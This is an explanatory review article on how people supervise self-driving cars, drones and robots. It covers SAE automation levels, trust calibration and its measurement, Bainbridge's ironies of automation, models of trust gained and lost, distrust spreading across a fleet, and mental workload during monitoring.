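# Trust, mental workload and deception in the human oversight of autonomous cars, robots and drones

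## What is left for a person to do when a vehicle drives or flies itself?

Human oversight of automated vehicles means supervising cars, ground robots and aircraft that steer themselves. The operator may sit in the driver's seat, at a desk in another city or in a ground station with several drones on one screen. Engineers call this work supervisory control. The operator sets a goal, watches the vehicle carry it out and steps in when something goes wrong. Psychologists studied supervisory control in process plants and cockpits decades before there were driverless taxis. They wanted to know whether operators trust automation as much as they should, and how much attention the job leaves them for anything else. With vehicles, there is also a worry that someone may deliberately feed false information to the vehicle and, through it, to the operator.

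### The jobs that remain

For road vehicles, the usual description of these jobs is J3016, a standard from the engineers' association SAE International titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does from second to second, such as steering, controlling speed, and spotting and responding to hazards, but not choosing the destination. The level of driving automation depends on who performs each part of that task and who performs the "fallback", the response when the system fails or the car is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for.

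| Level | What the engaged system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches road and system constantly, corrects at once |
| 3 | Drives, within its design conditions | May look away, but must take over on request or after an evident failure |
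| 4 | Drives and handles its own fallback, within its design conditions | Rides as a passenger, or dispatches or assists from afar |
| 5 | The same, wherever a human could drive | The same |

An automation level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can run at Level 1 on a country road and at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam.

The person's job changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, according to a chart printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3 the person only has to be "receptive", which SAE International explains by comparison with a fire alarm, since people can respond to an alarm without having watched it. A receptive user should notice a burst tyre, because the car pulls to one side, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror. After the system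 issues a request to intervene, it keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready.

These roles specify what a person should do at each level of automation. According to SAE, a driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 feature is engaged still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Finding out what a person actually does therefore requires observation.

Carmakers have lately been moving back towards systems that the driver must supervise. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS, and Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. The manufacturer is also liable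 while a Level 3 system is driving. "Level 2+", an industry label rather than an SAE level, covers systems that can steer hands-free on motorways in many markets while the driver stays responsible. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, describes the same shift across the industry. If it continues, more drivers will have to supervise cars that rarely make mistakes.

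At Level 4 the operator leaves the vehicle. SAE distinguishes two remote jobs that newspapers often confuse. A remote assistant advises a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving. For example, when a car stops for a large object in its lane, the assistant might see through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car it may drive over it. A remote driver brakes, steers and accelerates in real time. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, and in 2020 Waymo became the first of these companies to offer Level 4 rides, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Kommersant counted no Level 5 systems at the start of 2026.

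SAE's levels apply only to vehicles on public roads. In the air, the supervisor of several uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs) assigns routes and targets, follows the aircraft on a map and deals with whichever one has trouble. The pilot of a crewed aircraft with automated navigation enters a route, lets the autopilot fly it and checks progress against other instruments. A car in difficulty can usually come to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition, but an aeroplane has to keep flying while somebody works out what is wrong with it.

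### One pass through the loop

All of these jobs share a cycle, which can be illustrated by a drone inspecting a power line. Sensors on board (a satellite receiver, a camera and accelerometers) take readings of the world, which includes the drone itself, the line, the wind and the navigation satellites. Software merges the readings into a single best estimate of where the drone is and how fast it is moving. The display shows this estimate as an icon on a map. The operator compares the icon with what she expected to see, makes a judgement, and then either gives a command, such as a new waypoint or an order to hold position, or does nothing. The drone moves, which changes the world slightly, and the cycle starts again.

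Deception usually enters early, in the surroundings or at the sensors, for instance through a counterfeit satellite signal or a doctored road sign. The software processes a plausible false reading as it would a true one, and the icon on the display looks normal. The autopilot can even mask the error, because it steers to keep the estimated position on the planned route. If a false signal shifts the estimate 50 metres east, the autopilot steers west until the icon is back on the route, which leaves the drone itself 50 metres west of the route.

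Automation can also hide accidental faults. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects until they are beyond control. This happened on a China Airlines jet in 1985. One engine lost power, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, and the crew did not understand the problem. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled right and dived.

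Trust and workload matter later, when the operator makes her judgement. If she trusts the drone, she may accept the icon without comparing it with the video. She may also fail to compare them because she is busy with five other drones, even if she doesn't trust this one. The two lapses look the same to an observer, which is one reason researchers need separate terms for them.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

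Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the vehicle will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the act of leaving a task to the vehicle. An operator can trust a vehicle without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. A driver may be quite sure that her car can hold its lane and still steer by hand over a mountain pass because she enjoys it. An overloaded supervisor may distrust one drone's navigation but leave it on autopilot because another drone is running out of battery.

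Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She read this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. It also shows that reliance can depend on who is present, so an experimenter can't tell what operators think of the automation just from seeing them leave it on.

Overtrust is trusting a vehicle more than its ability warrants, undertrust is trusting it less, and calibration is how closely trust matches ability. Parasuraman and Riley introduced the corresponding terms for behaviour in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned,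 and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Misuse of automation does not always come from overtrust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists other causes, including operators not realising that they can choose between automatic and manual control. Parasuraman and Riley thought automation use was hard to predict, because trust, workload and risk interact and people differ a great deal.

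Misuse is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions over contrary evidence, even when that evidence is correct. This bias can lead to errors of commission, as when a pilot turns as the navigation computer directs although the compass disagrees, and errors of omission, as when a driver fails to brake for a stationary lorry because no warning sounded. Researchers also describe complacency, in which the operator hardly checks the system at all, but they have not agreed on whether it is a separate phenomenon or another aspect of automation bias.

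Mental workload is the share of an operator's limited attention and processing capacity that a task demands. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator can have a low workload and still lack situation awareness, as when a driver with almost nothing to do doesn't know what is in the lane beside her.

### How researchers put numbers on workload and trust

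The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. She then picks the scale that contributed more to her workload from each of the 15 possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it. The ratings below are invented, for a supervisor who has just finished a busy mission with four drones.

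| Scale | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,010 |

Her score is 1,010 divided by 15, or about 67. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which here gives 53. The two versions of the questionnaire thus differ by 14 points for the same person and mission, so a reader who compares studies has to check which version each team used. No score marks the point at which oversight fails. The operator also answers after the mission, so the index combines half a minute of panic and twenty minutes of boredom into one number.

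The standard questionnaire for trust comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a US Air Force report that became a journal article in 2000. *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems* had criticized earlier questionnaires for lacking an empirically generated scale and for not separating trust from distrust. Jian's team used cluster analysis to group words that people connect with trust in machines, and turned these groups into 12 statements. Five express distrust ("The system is deceptive") and seven express trust ("I am confident in the system"). The operator rates each from 1 to 7. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and take the mean of all 12 as a single score. A driver who gives 2 to every distrust item and 5 to every trust item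 scores 65 divided by 12, or 5.4.

The scale is popular despite weaknesses in how it was developed. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) noted that the developers tested single words, never reported how they turned the words into statements, and may not have tested the statements at all. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original form skews answers towards the positive end. A mean of 5.4 is therefore poor evidence that a driver trusts her car too much. Comparing two groups who filled in the same form is more informative, but it still measures only attitude, and Gutzwiller and colleagues caution that trust may not perfectly predict reliance.

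### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote a short paper about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She criticized designers who consider human operators unreliable and automate as much as possible. People still have to do the tasks that these designers cannot work out how to automate. In practice, people monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

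Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that the experienced operator may have become a novice again after a long spell of monitoring. Yet when operators have to take over, something is probably wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. They also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the plant, whereas a Level 3 driver gets several seconds. The comparison is rough because a motorway is a simpler scene than a chemical plant, but the difference in time is very large.

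Monitoring is also hard for people. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments going back to 1950, argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that watching for rare faults is "humanly impossible" and that an alarm must do it, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If designers installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no good way of checking its decisions as it makes them.

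SAE Level 2 depends on the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people could not do. Her objection about the log also applies to the cameras that check a driver's gaze, because eyes can rest on the road while the mind is elsewhere. Level 3 uses her remedy, the alarm, so her question about an alarm that fails to sound applies to it too.

Her paper is an argument, though, and reports no new experiment. A driver in traffic has far more to look at than someone facing a static panel, and gets practice whenever the car is in manual control. Her argument is probably stronger for a drone supervisor, who may have little or no practice in flying by hand. It looks weakest for a remote assistant whose vehicle has already stopped safely and called for help, since Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed.

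She proposed modest remedies, namely some hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, regular simulator practice. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies more than fixed responses. She called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. The car industry has begun to write such training down. In August 2026 AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, published voluntary guidance for remote assistants that covers qualification, recurrent and remedial training, interface design and staff well-being.

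## How do operators come to trust or distrust an autonomous vehicle?

Very few operators can inspect the software that controls their vehicle, so they judge it by what it has done so far, what they understand of how it works, and what they believe its makers built it to do. Lee and See, in their 2004 article on trust in automation, called these three bases of trust performance, process and purpose.

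The supervisor of a power-line drone might base her trust on its performance, process and purpose. She has watched it keep its distance from two hundred pylons (performance). She knows that it checks its satellite position against its camera, so losing one of the two need not send it into a cable (process). She also knows that the manufacturer built it for inspections in gusty wind (purpose). These bases can support different levels of trust. Watching the drone pass two hundred pylons in calm weather has taught her little about how it would handle a gale, and nothing about how it would respond to a counterfeit satellite signal, which it has never received. Some knowledge of process might help her judge both.

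Of the bases of trust in Lee and See's theory, experimenters mostly vary performance, since it is easy to make a simulated drone fail and then ask people what they think of it. Purpose is harder to study. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), a drone chose between two search locations, and the participant could overrule it and fly it herself, but lost three points if she did. Afterwards she rated separately whether the drone was excellent at finding targets in all weather and whether it tried to find more targets by choosing the riskier option. A supervisor could agree with both statements and still take over because she thinks the drone takes more risks than she would.

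In *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, Atkinson (2015) studied a related belief for the US Air Force, that a machine acts in its user's interest. His evidence suggested that people judge autonomous systems by some of the qualities they use to judge one another, such as competence, predictability and openness. But when participants rated the importance of each quality in the abstract, their answers poorly predicted what they actually delegated. He also designed a test of benevolence with a rescue robot in a simulated city, but the project ended before the trials were finished. The case for purpose as a basis of trust therefore still rests mostly on argument.

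Hoff and Bashir (2015) classified trust by where it comes from. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the surroundings and, according to *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, the operator's mood, engagement and fatigue. Learned trust comes from a system's reputation and from using it. A tired driver in fog may therefore trust her car less than she did that morning, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

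These layers help explain why newcomers rarely start out neutral. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021), an online study of a simulated Level 2 car, participants on one of the drives began with an average trust of about 77 out of 100. Those who reported good earlier experience with vehicle automation began at 88.6. Participants had seen only a short tutorial on this car, so most of their trust must have come from somewhere else.

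### Trust and self-confidence

Whether a person hands over control depends on their confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the automation. Lee and Moray showed this in the early 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and the experimenters introduced faults. Participants tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own skill, and manual control when their self-confidence was greater.

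Whether a driver relies on an automated system depends on the difference between her trust in the system and her confidence in her own skill. Suppose that two drivers both rate their trust in a parking system at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The driver who rates her confidence in her own parking at 0.8 will probably steer, and the one who rates hers at 0.4 will probably let the car do it.

A drone supervisor who has never flown by hand may leave a drone on autopilot even if she distrusts it, because she expects to do worse herself. Skill can fade, as Bainbridge pointed out, but confidence may not fade at the same speed. A driver who hasn't steered through heavy traffic for months may still feel sure that she can, and take over when she should not. The principle of comparing trust with self-confidence carries over to vehicles, but there is no reason to expect the same numbers on a road as in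 a simulated pasteurisation plant, where nobody gets hurt.

### A formula for gains and losses

Guo and Yang proposed a simple account of how trust changes with experience in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). They describe trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve that runs from 0 to 1 like the rating scale on which people report their trust. Two numbers set its shape. One, a, grows with the vehicle's successes, and the other, b, grows with its failures. Expected trust is then

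trust = a / (a + b)

After each task, the model adds a fixed weight to *a* if the vehicle succeeded or to *b* if it failed. The weights can differ, so a failure can count for more than a success. In the invented example below, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 5.

| Moment | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 20 | 2 | 0.91 |
| After one failure | 20 | 7 | 0.74 |
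| After 25 further successes | 45 | 7 | 0.87 |
| After 50 further successes | 70 | 7 | 0.91 |

A trust of 0.91 means that a is ten times as large as b. The failure adds 5 to b, so a has to grow by 50 to restore the ratio.

Part of this slow recovery comes from the operator's high starting trust rather than the heavier weight. If the failure counted for only 1, trust would fall from 0.91 to 0.87 and would still need ten successes to recover. Slow recovery is therefore weak evidence that people weigh failures more heavily than successes. Showing that requires estimating the two weights.

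A failure also lowers trust less when the operator has a longer record. An operator with a = 200 and b = 20 also starts at 0.91, but the same failure takes her only to 0.89. A near-beginner with a = 2 and b = 0.2 drops to 0.28. All three need 50 successes to return to their starting trust. This fits with *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019), which cites earlier studies in which errors harmed trust more when they came early. In the formula, however, the extra harm is temporary. Because the formula only adds up successes and failures, two operators who start alike and see the same events in a different order end with the same trust. In real operators, the effect of an early failure may well last longer.

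### How well the formula fits people

In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who had worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. Its predictions typically missed the reported trust by about seven points out of 100 (a root-mean-square error of 0.072). That is a good fit for such a simple rule, though it doesn't prove that people keep anything like a count in their heads.

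In 2021, Liu and colleagues examined the asymmetry more directly by showing 239 people in the United States a recorded drive through ten junctions. At most junctions the car began to slow more than 60 metres before the stop line and came to a smooth halt. At others it began to slow less than 25 metres before the line and braked hard. Participants reported their trust after each junction and could press a key whenever they would have taken over. To track how trust was lost and recovered, the researchers used the 138 participants whose drives included a late stop with more junctions after it.

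Trust rose gradually while the car drove smoothly, fell sharply after the first late stop, and then recovered more slowly than it had grown. On a drive with late stops at junctions six and ten, the first lowered trust much more than the second. The formula gives the same pattern. With the weights from the table, trust falls by 0.17 after the first failure and by 0.11 after a second failure that follows three successes.

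The "failures" in this study were mild because the car always stopped, and the participants watched a video at home. Only three junctions separated the two late stops, so the study does not show whether trust would eventually have returned to its old level.

In 2019, Sheng and colleagues asked 19 students in a moving simulator to adjust a five-point trust rating with buttons on the steering wheel. Each drive contained four hazards, such as a crossing pedestrian or a slow cyclist, and an alarm that might sound, stay silent or go off for no reason. Average trust was 3.51 when all four alarms worked and 3.18 when all four were missing, a significant difference. With a single false alarm late in the drive, it was 3.44. The effects of missed and false alarms are hard to compare because students experienced four missed alarms but only one false alarm. Neither the weather nor the option of taking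 over had a significant effect. The score was also set to zero whenever a student drove by hand, so it mixes trust with reliance.

Their second-by-second record shows that during stretches of at least 30 seconds in which nothing happened, students raised their trust in 86 drives and lowered it in 51. They seem to have counted an uneventful half-minute as a small success. After a late false alarm, trust fell within ten seconds in 21 of 75 drives but rose in 17. Some students may have taken the alarm as a sign that the car was monitoring for hazards. A model that counts every false alarm as a failure would wrongly predict that those students' trust fell.

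People also differ in how their trust changes. Liu and colleagues sorted their participants into "confident" and "skeptical" groups. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly and kept more of it during recovery. Separate models for the two groups predicted trust better than one model for everyone or models for simple demographic groups. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found three patterns among people who received recommendations from a robot. "Bayesian decision makers" updated their trust much as a statistical rule would. The trust of "oscillators" swung back and forth, and they reported more frustration. "Disbelievers" expected less of the robot and were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others.

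Different starting values and weights let the formula represent a confident or a skeptical driver. Oscillators are harder to represent because each new event changes a/(a+b) less as the record grows, so the formula always predicts that trust will stabilize.

Since then, modellers have tried to predict reliance as well as trust. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, put 16 drivers in a simulator with a Level 3 car and sent them through streets with and without construction zones. The drivers could switch the automation on and off as they liked. At junctions they rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident. The model updates each of the three every second with a rule of the same form:

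new trust = p × old trust + q × difficulty of the road + r

Difficulty is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that p is 0.98, q is −0.006 and r is 0.016 for some driver. Her trust then stays at 0.8 on quiet streets and drifts towards 0.5 in a construction zone. In the model, she uses the automation if her trust is above a personal threshold, if her perceived risk is below a second personal threshold, or if her workload is above a third. If her trust threshold is 0.7 and neither of the other conditions holds, she takes the wheel about 20 seconds after entering the zone.

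The automation in this study never made a mistake, but the drivers didn't know in advance that it wouldn't. The model can therefore represent a driver whose trust changes because the road looks difficult, which a count of successes and failures cannot. For most participants, trust, perceived risk or both accounted for the switching. Workload mattered for only one, which Jeevanandam and Jain attribute to the lack of a second task. They fitted each model to a driver's whole trajectory and checked it on the same data, and the fit was good for several of the 16 drivers but not all. The model is best read as a compact description of what those drivers did. It leaves out self-confidence, which some older models include, and it cannot show how drivers would have responded to a failure.

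### One faulty drone among several

An operator who supervises several vehicles must also decide whether a fault in one is a reason to distrust the others. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. The driver's trust is component-specific if she then distrusts only the cruise control, and system-wide if she also begins to doubt the car's other automated systems. Researchers call the loss of trust in components that still work the pull-down effect, or contagion.

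The first evidence came from a laboratory task that loosely resembled flying a drone. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 participants keep a simulated UAV on target while watching two gauges, each with an automated aid that pointed out faults. The aids were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable. When one aid was unreliable, participants also relied less on the perfect one. This result may not hold for systems with more aids, because the unreliable aid made up half of this one.

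*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) summarises two later experiments, one with four gauges and one with eight. In both, a single unreliable aid lowered trust in the others. With eight gauges, the unreliable aid's false alarms lowered that trust more than its missed faults did.

The same article reports two new online studies. In the first, 94 Americans imagined a four-hour flight. Some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had explained the error. They then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screen. In the second, 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full, and rated four other systems, including the cruise control and the antilock brakes. In both studies,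 people who read about a malfunction trusted the other devices less than people who read about an uneventful trip did. Age, gender and income did not predict who lost the most trust. People who reported strong negative feelings about failing automation lost more, but those feelings explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Rice and colleagues treat this as a widespread effect, which is probably an accurate description of what people say, but it is less clear whether the effect is an error. Someone who finds a false fuel warning in a rental car has learned something about how the company maintains its cars, and it is reasonable to wonder about the brakes. In the gauge experiments the aids were independent, so losing trust in a perfect one was a mistake. Real drones in a fleet, however, often run the same software. If one of them misreads a reflection as open sky, the others may too,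 and a supervisor would be wrong to keep trusting them just because they haven't failed yet.

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports the results of an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Janine Mator and three colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some active and some retired, each flew six missions in a cockpit simulator alongside four UAVs. They had to watch the UAVs for errors, report anything odd and finally pick one to strike a target on the ground. All four UAVs worked in two of the missions, and one misbehaved in each of the other four.

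Slides by Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe the design in more detail. The faulty UAV fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager mentioned it over the headset. After each mission, the pilots rated their trust in the UAVs and how demanding the mission had been, on seven-point scales. Their choice of UAV for the strike was the behavioural measure. To test whether visible differences would stop distrust from spreading, the researchers gave all four UAVs the same type name in some missions and used two types in others.

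When one of the four UAVs was faulty, the pilots did not trust the healthy ones significantly less, but they found the faulty one more demanding to manage. Lyons was surprised that mixing the two types made no detectable difference, though he thought the missions might not have given the pilots enough reason to care about the types.

Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest pull-down effect among experts. The study also had no comparison group of novices in the same simulator, so expertise is only one of several possible reasons why the result differs from the gauge experiments. Other possible reasons are that the fault was brief and easy to see, and that the battle manager made sure everyone learned about it. A pilot who knows exactly which aircraft lagged has little reason to suspect the other three, and much less reason for general suspicion than someone who knows only that an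 alarm was wrong. Lyons told Dolan that the findings needed replication with other people and in other settings.

### Pilots and automatic ground collision avoidance

Experiments last an hour or two. The best-studied case of trust developing over years is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which is used in crewed aircraft and is meant to stop pilots from flying into the ground. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, it briefly takes over the controls and corrects the flight path if the pilot has lost consciousness under high acceleration.

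This reliance is unusual because a pilot who has blacked out, unlike the supervisor of a drone, cannot monitor the vehicle or step in. It comes close to a definition of trust that *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* quotes from Mayer and colleagues, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control it.

Pilots did not like the idea of the system at first. Lyons, who studied their reactions, told Air University that they had come to appreciate it because it could save their lives, and that it rarely interfered with their flying. By his count at the time, it had saved four pilots since 2014.

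In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Lyons and colleagues traced test pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS to its low number of needless activations, recovery manoeuvres that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that let pilots see the system work. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues conducted semi-structured interviews with F-16 pilots in the field, as the first year of a longer study.

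The test pilots' reasons match Lee and See's bases of trust fairly well. Needless activations concern performance, and a familiar manoeuvre gives the pilot some grasp of process. The reasons fit the success-and-failure formula less well. Auto-GCAS does nothing on an ordinary flight, so a pilot may never personally see it succeed in her career. She can still notice the absence of false alarms, much as Sheng's students raised their trust when nothing happened, and hear about a colleague it saved.

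Interviews can show which reasons pilots give, but not how much each reason contributed. Atkinson found that stated priorities predict delegation poorly, so the reasons shouldn't be taken at face value. Pilots may also complain less to an interviewer who works for their employer.

### Repair after a failure

In the formula, only further successes restore trust. Designers have looked for quicker ways, such as limiting the consequences of a fault. *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020) reports a simulation in which a faulty UAV disturbed the rest of its swarm while the swarm responded to changing tasks. A repair method then reduced the faulty UAV's influence on the others. Participants trusted the repaired swarm more than the disturbed one, and after the repair, the level of the fault made little difference to their trust.

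This is good for the mission but mixed for oversight. If an operator's trust stays the same whether a fault is slight or serious, it no longer reflects the condition of her swarm. Bainbridge's worry about camouflaged failures applies here, and a swarm that compensates for its faults should probably alert the supervisor when it does.

Another way to restore trust is to explain what went wrong. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots compared their role to that of a parent. While the machine was still developing, they would feel responsible for its behaviour and might keep trusting it even if it acted unethically. Once they considered it mature, they would lose trust in it for the same actions. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had processed the situation,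 though they worried about their ability to do so. The pilots had mostly not yet worked with such machines, so the interviews record expectations, not a measured recovery of trust.

A convincing repair or a clear explanation can restore an operator's trust in a vehicle or swarm before anyone has removed the cause of the fault. This renewed trust is well calibrated only if the system has also become safer.

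### From conversation to driving

In the pull-down effect, distrust spreads from one device to another. Trust might spread as well, and this question has become pressing now that cars talk with their drivers. A driver may spend weeks getting sensible, fluent answers about routes and restaurants before she needs to decide whether to let the car handle a difficult merge. The car offers to do the merging in the same voice, although the software that steers may be quite separate from the software that talks.

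*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, October 2026) examines the possibility that a driver who trusts a car's advice might come to rely more on its driving. When one interface presents navigation advice, explanations of hazards and help with control, the driver finds it harder to see the boundaries between these capabilities. But Feng also describes a driver who likes the route suggestions and still won't delegate a hard manoeuvre. She calls the spread from advice to driving "a mechanism to investigate", and her paper synthesises earlier research without adding an experiment.

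Research on pull-down shows that distrust can spread from one component to another in the laboratory, but researchers did not detect this among thirteen pilots. The components in these studies did similar jobs or shared a vehicle, and none of the studies tested whether good performance at one job makes people overtrust automation at another. Experimenters have mostly studied how much a human-like voice or a friendly name contributes to trust separately from the quality of the driving.

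Feng proposes a test that varies the quality of a car's advice and the quality of its driving separately while keeping the presentation comparable. The simplest version uses four cars, one for each combination of good or poor advice and good or poor driving. If drivers delegate more or watch the road less in the car with good advice and poor driving than in the car that is poor at both, their trust in the advice has wrongly spread to the driving. Feng wants researchers to observe delegation, monitoring and reactions to the car's limits, since a favourable rating of "the car" could refer to any of its abilities. She also wants repeated measurements, because nobody knows how long such an effect would last.

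Feng's argument also applies to repairing trust. After a driving error, a car that talks well could apologise, explain and answer questions, and the driver might accept it again before its driving has improved. Feng therefore suggests judging a repair by what the driver later delegates and to which capability, as well as by her immediate reaction. Software updates raise a similar problem because they can change overnight how well a car drives, and the driver's trust is then based on the record of a system she no longer has.

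## How does mental workload change the quality of oversight?

An operator can trust her vehicle as much as is warranted and still miss a fault. Checking takes attention, and she may be using all of hers on another task, or her attention may have drifted after an hour in which nothing happened.

### A limited supply of attention

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in 1973 that people have a limited capacity for attention, which they divide among their tasks. *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) builds on his model. Capacity varies with a person's state, so the same junction can be harder work for a tired driver than for a fresh one. People can also increase their capacity somewhat by making an effort. The demands of a task depend partly on the standard that the operator sets herself. A drone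 supervisor who only wants to keep every aircraft airborne has less to do than one who also wants sharp pictures.

Some tasks combine more easily than others, which a single mental capacity cannot explain. In 1981 Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several pools of resources. He described separate pools for seeing, hearing and feeling, for spatial and verbal thinking, and for responding by hand, foot and voice, plus one cognitive pool that all tasks share. Two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pools. A supervisor watching a map should therefore cope better with a spoken battery warning than with a written one. But deciding what to do about the battery draws on the shared pool either way.

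Stapel and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured this kind of competition on real motorways. A tone sounded in the car every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button strapped to her finger as soon as she heard it. During lane changes on a busy road, drivers responded about a quarter of a second later than usual. They missed 12 to 19 per cent of the tones during lane changes, compared with 2 to 4 per cent in the rest of the drive. They were also about a quarter of a second slower while talking, but not while somebody else talked. Hearing a tone and looking for a gap in traffic use different senses, so much of the delay probably arose in the shared pool, although some may have arisen because both tasks also needed a hand.

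Automating one task can free attention for the others. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 young adults do three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation: keep a target centred with a joystick, move fuel between tanks and watch four gauges. When the computer took over the joystick or the fuel, participants reacted faster to the gauges, although the advantage shrank with practice. But they supervised the automated job less well, and reported noticing only a quarter to a half of the small deviations the researchers had built into the computer's work.

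### Too much work and too little

At moderate workload, an operator generally performs well, and small changes in demand hardly matter. When demands exceed her capacity, her performance falls even if she tries harder. Suppose an operator supervising six drones receives two battery warnings and loses a video link within half a minute. She will probably first drop the checks that nothing on the screen prompts, such as comparing a drone's icon with its camera picture.

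Tasks that are monotonous or demand very little also harm oversight, because they make people drowsy, inattentive and slow to react. Workload can then rise even on an empty road, because a driver who notices she is getting sleepy has to make an effort to stay awake.

Psychologists call the decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge put the limit of effective watching at about half an hour. Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline. Some think monotony lets attention drift. Young and Stanton suggested in 2002 that capacity itself shrinks when a task demands little, so a driver has less of it to use when a hazard suddenly appears. Others think watching for rare events is hard work that wears people out.

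A study using a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car supports the exhaustion account. Participants watched for hazards that the automation might not handle, and they detected fewer as the drive went on. They also did worse when the researchers made monitoring more demanding, for instance by making the location of hazards less predictable. Participants reported high workload and stress, which would be surprising if they had too little to do.

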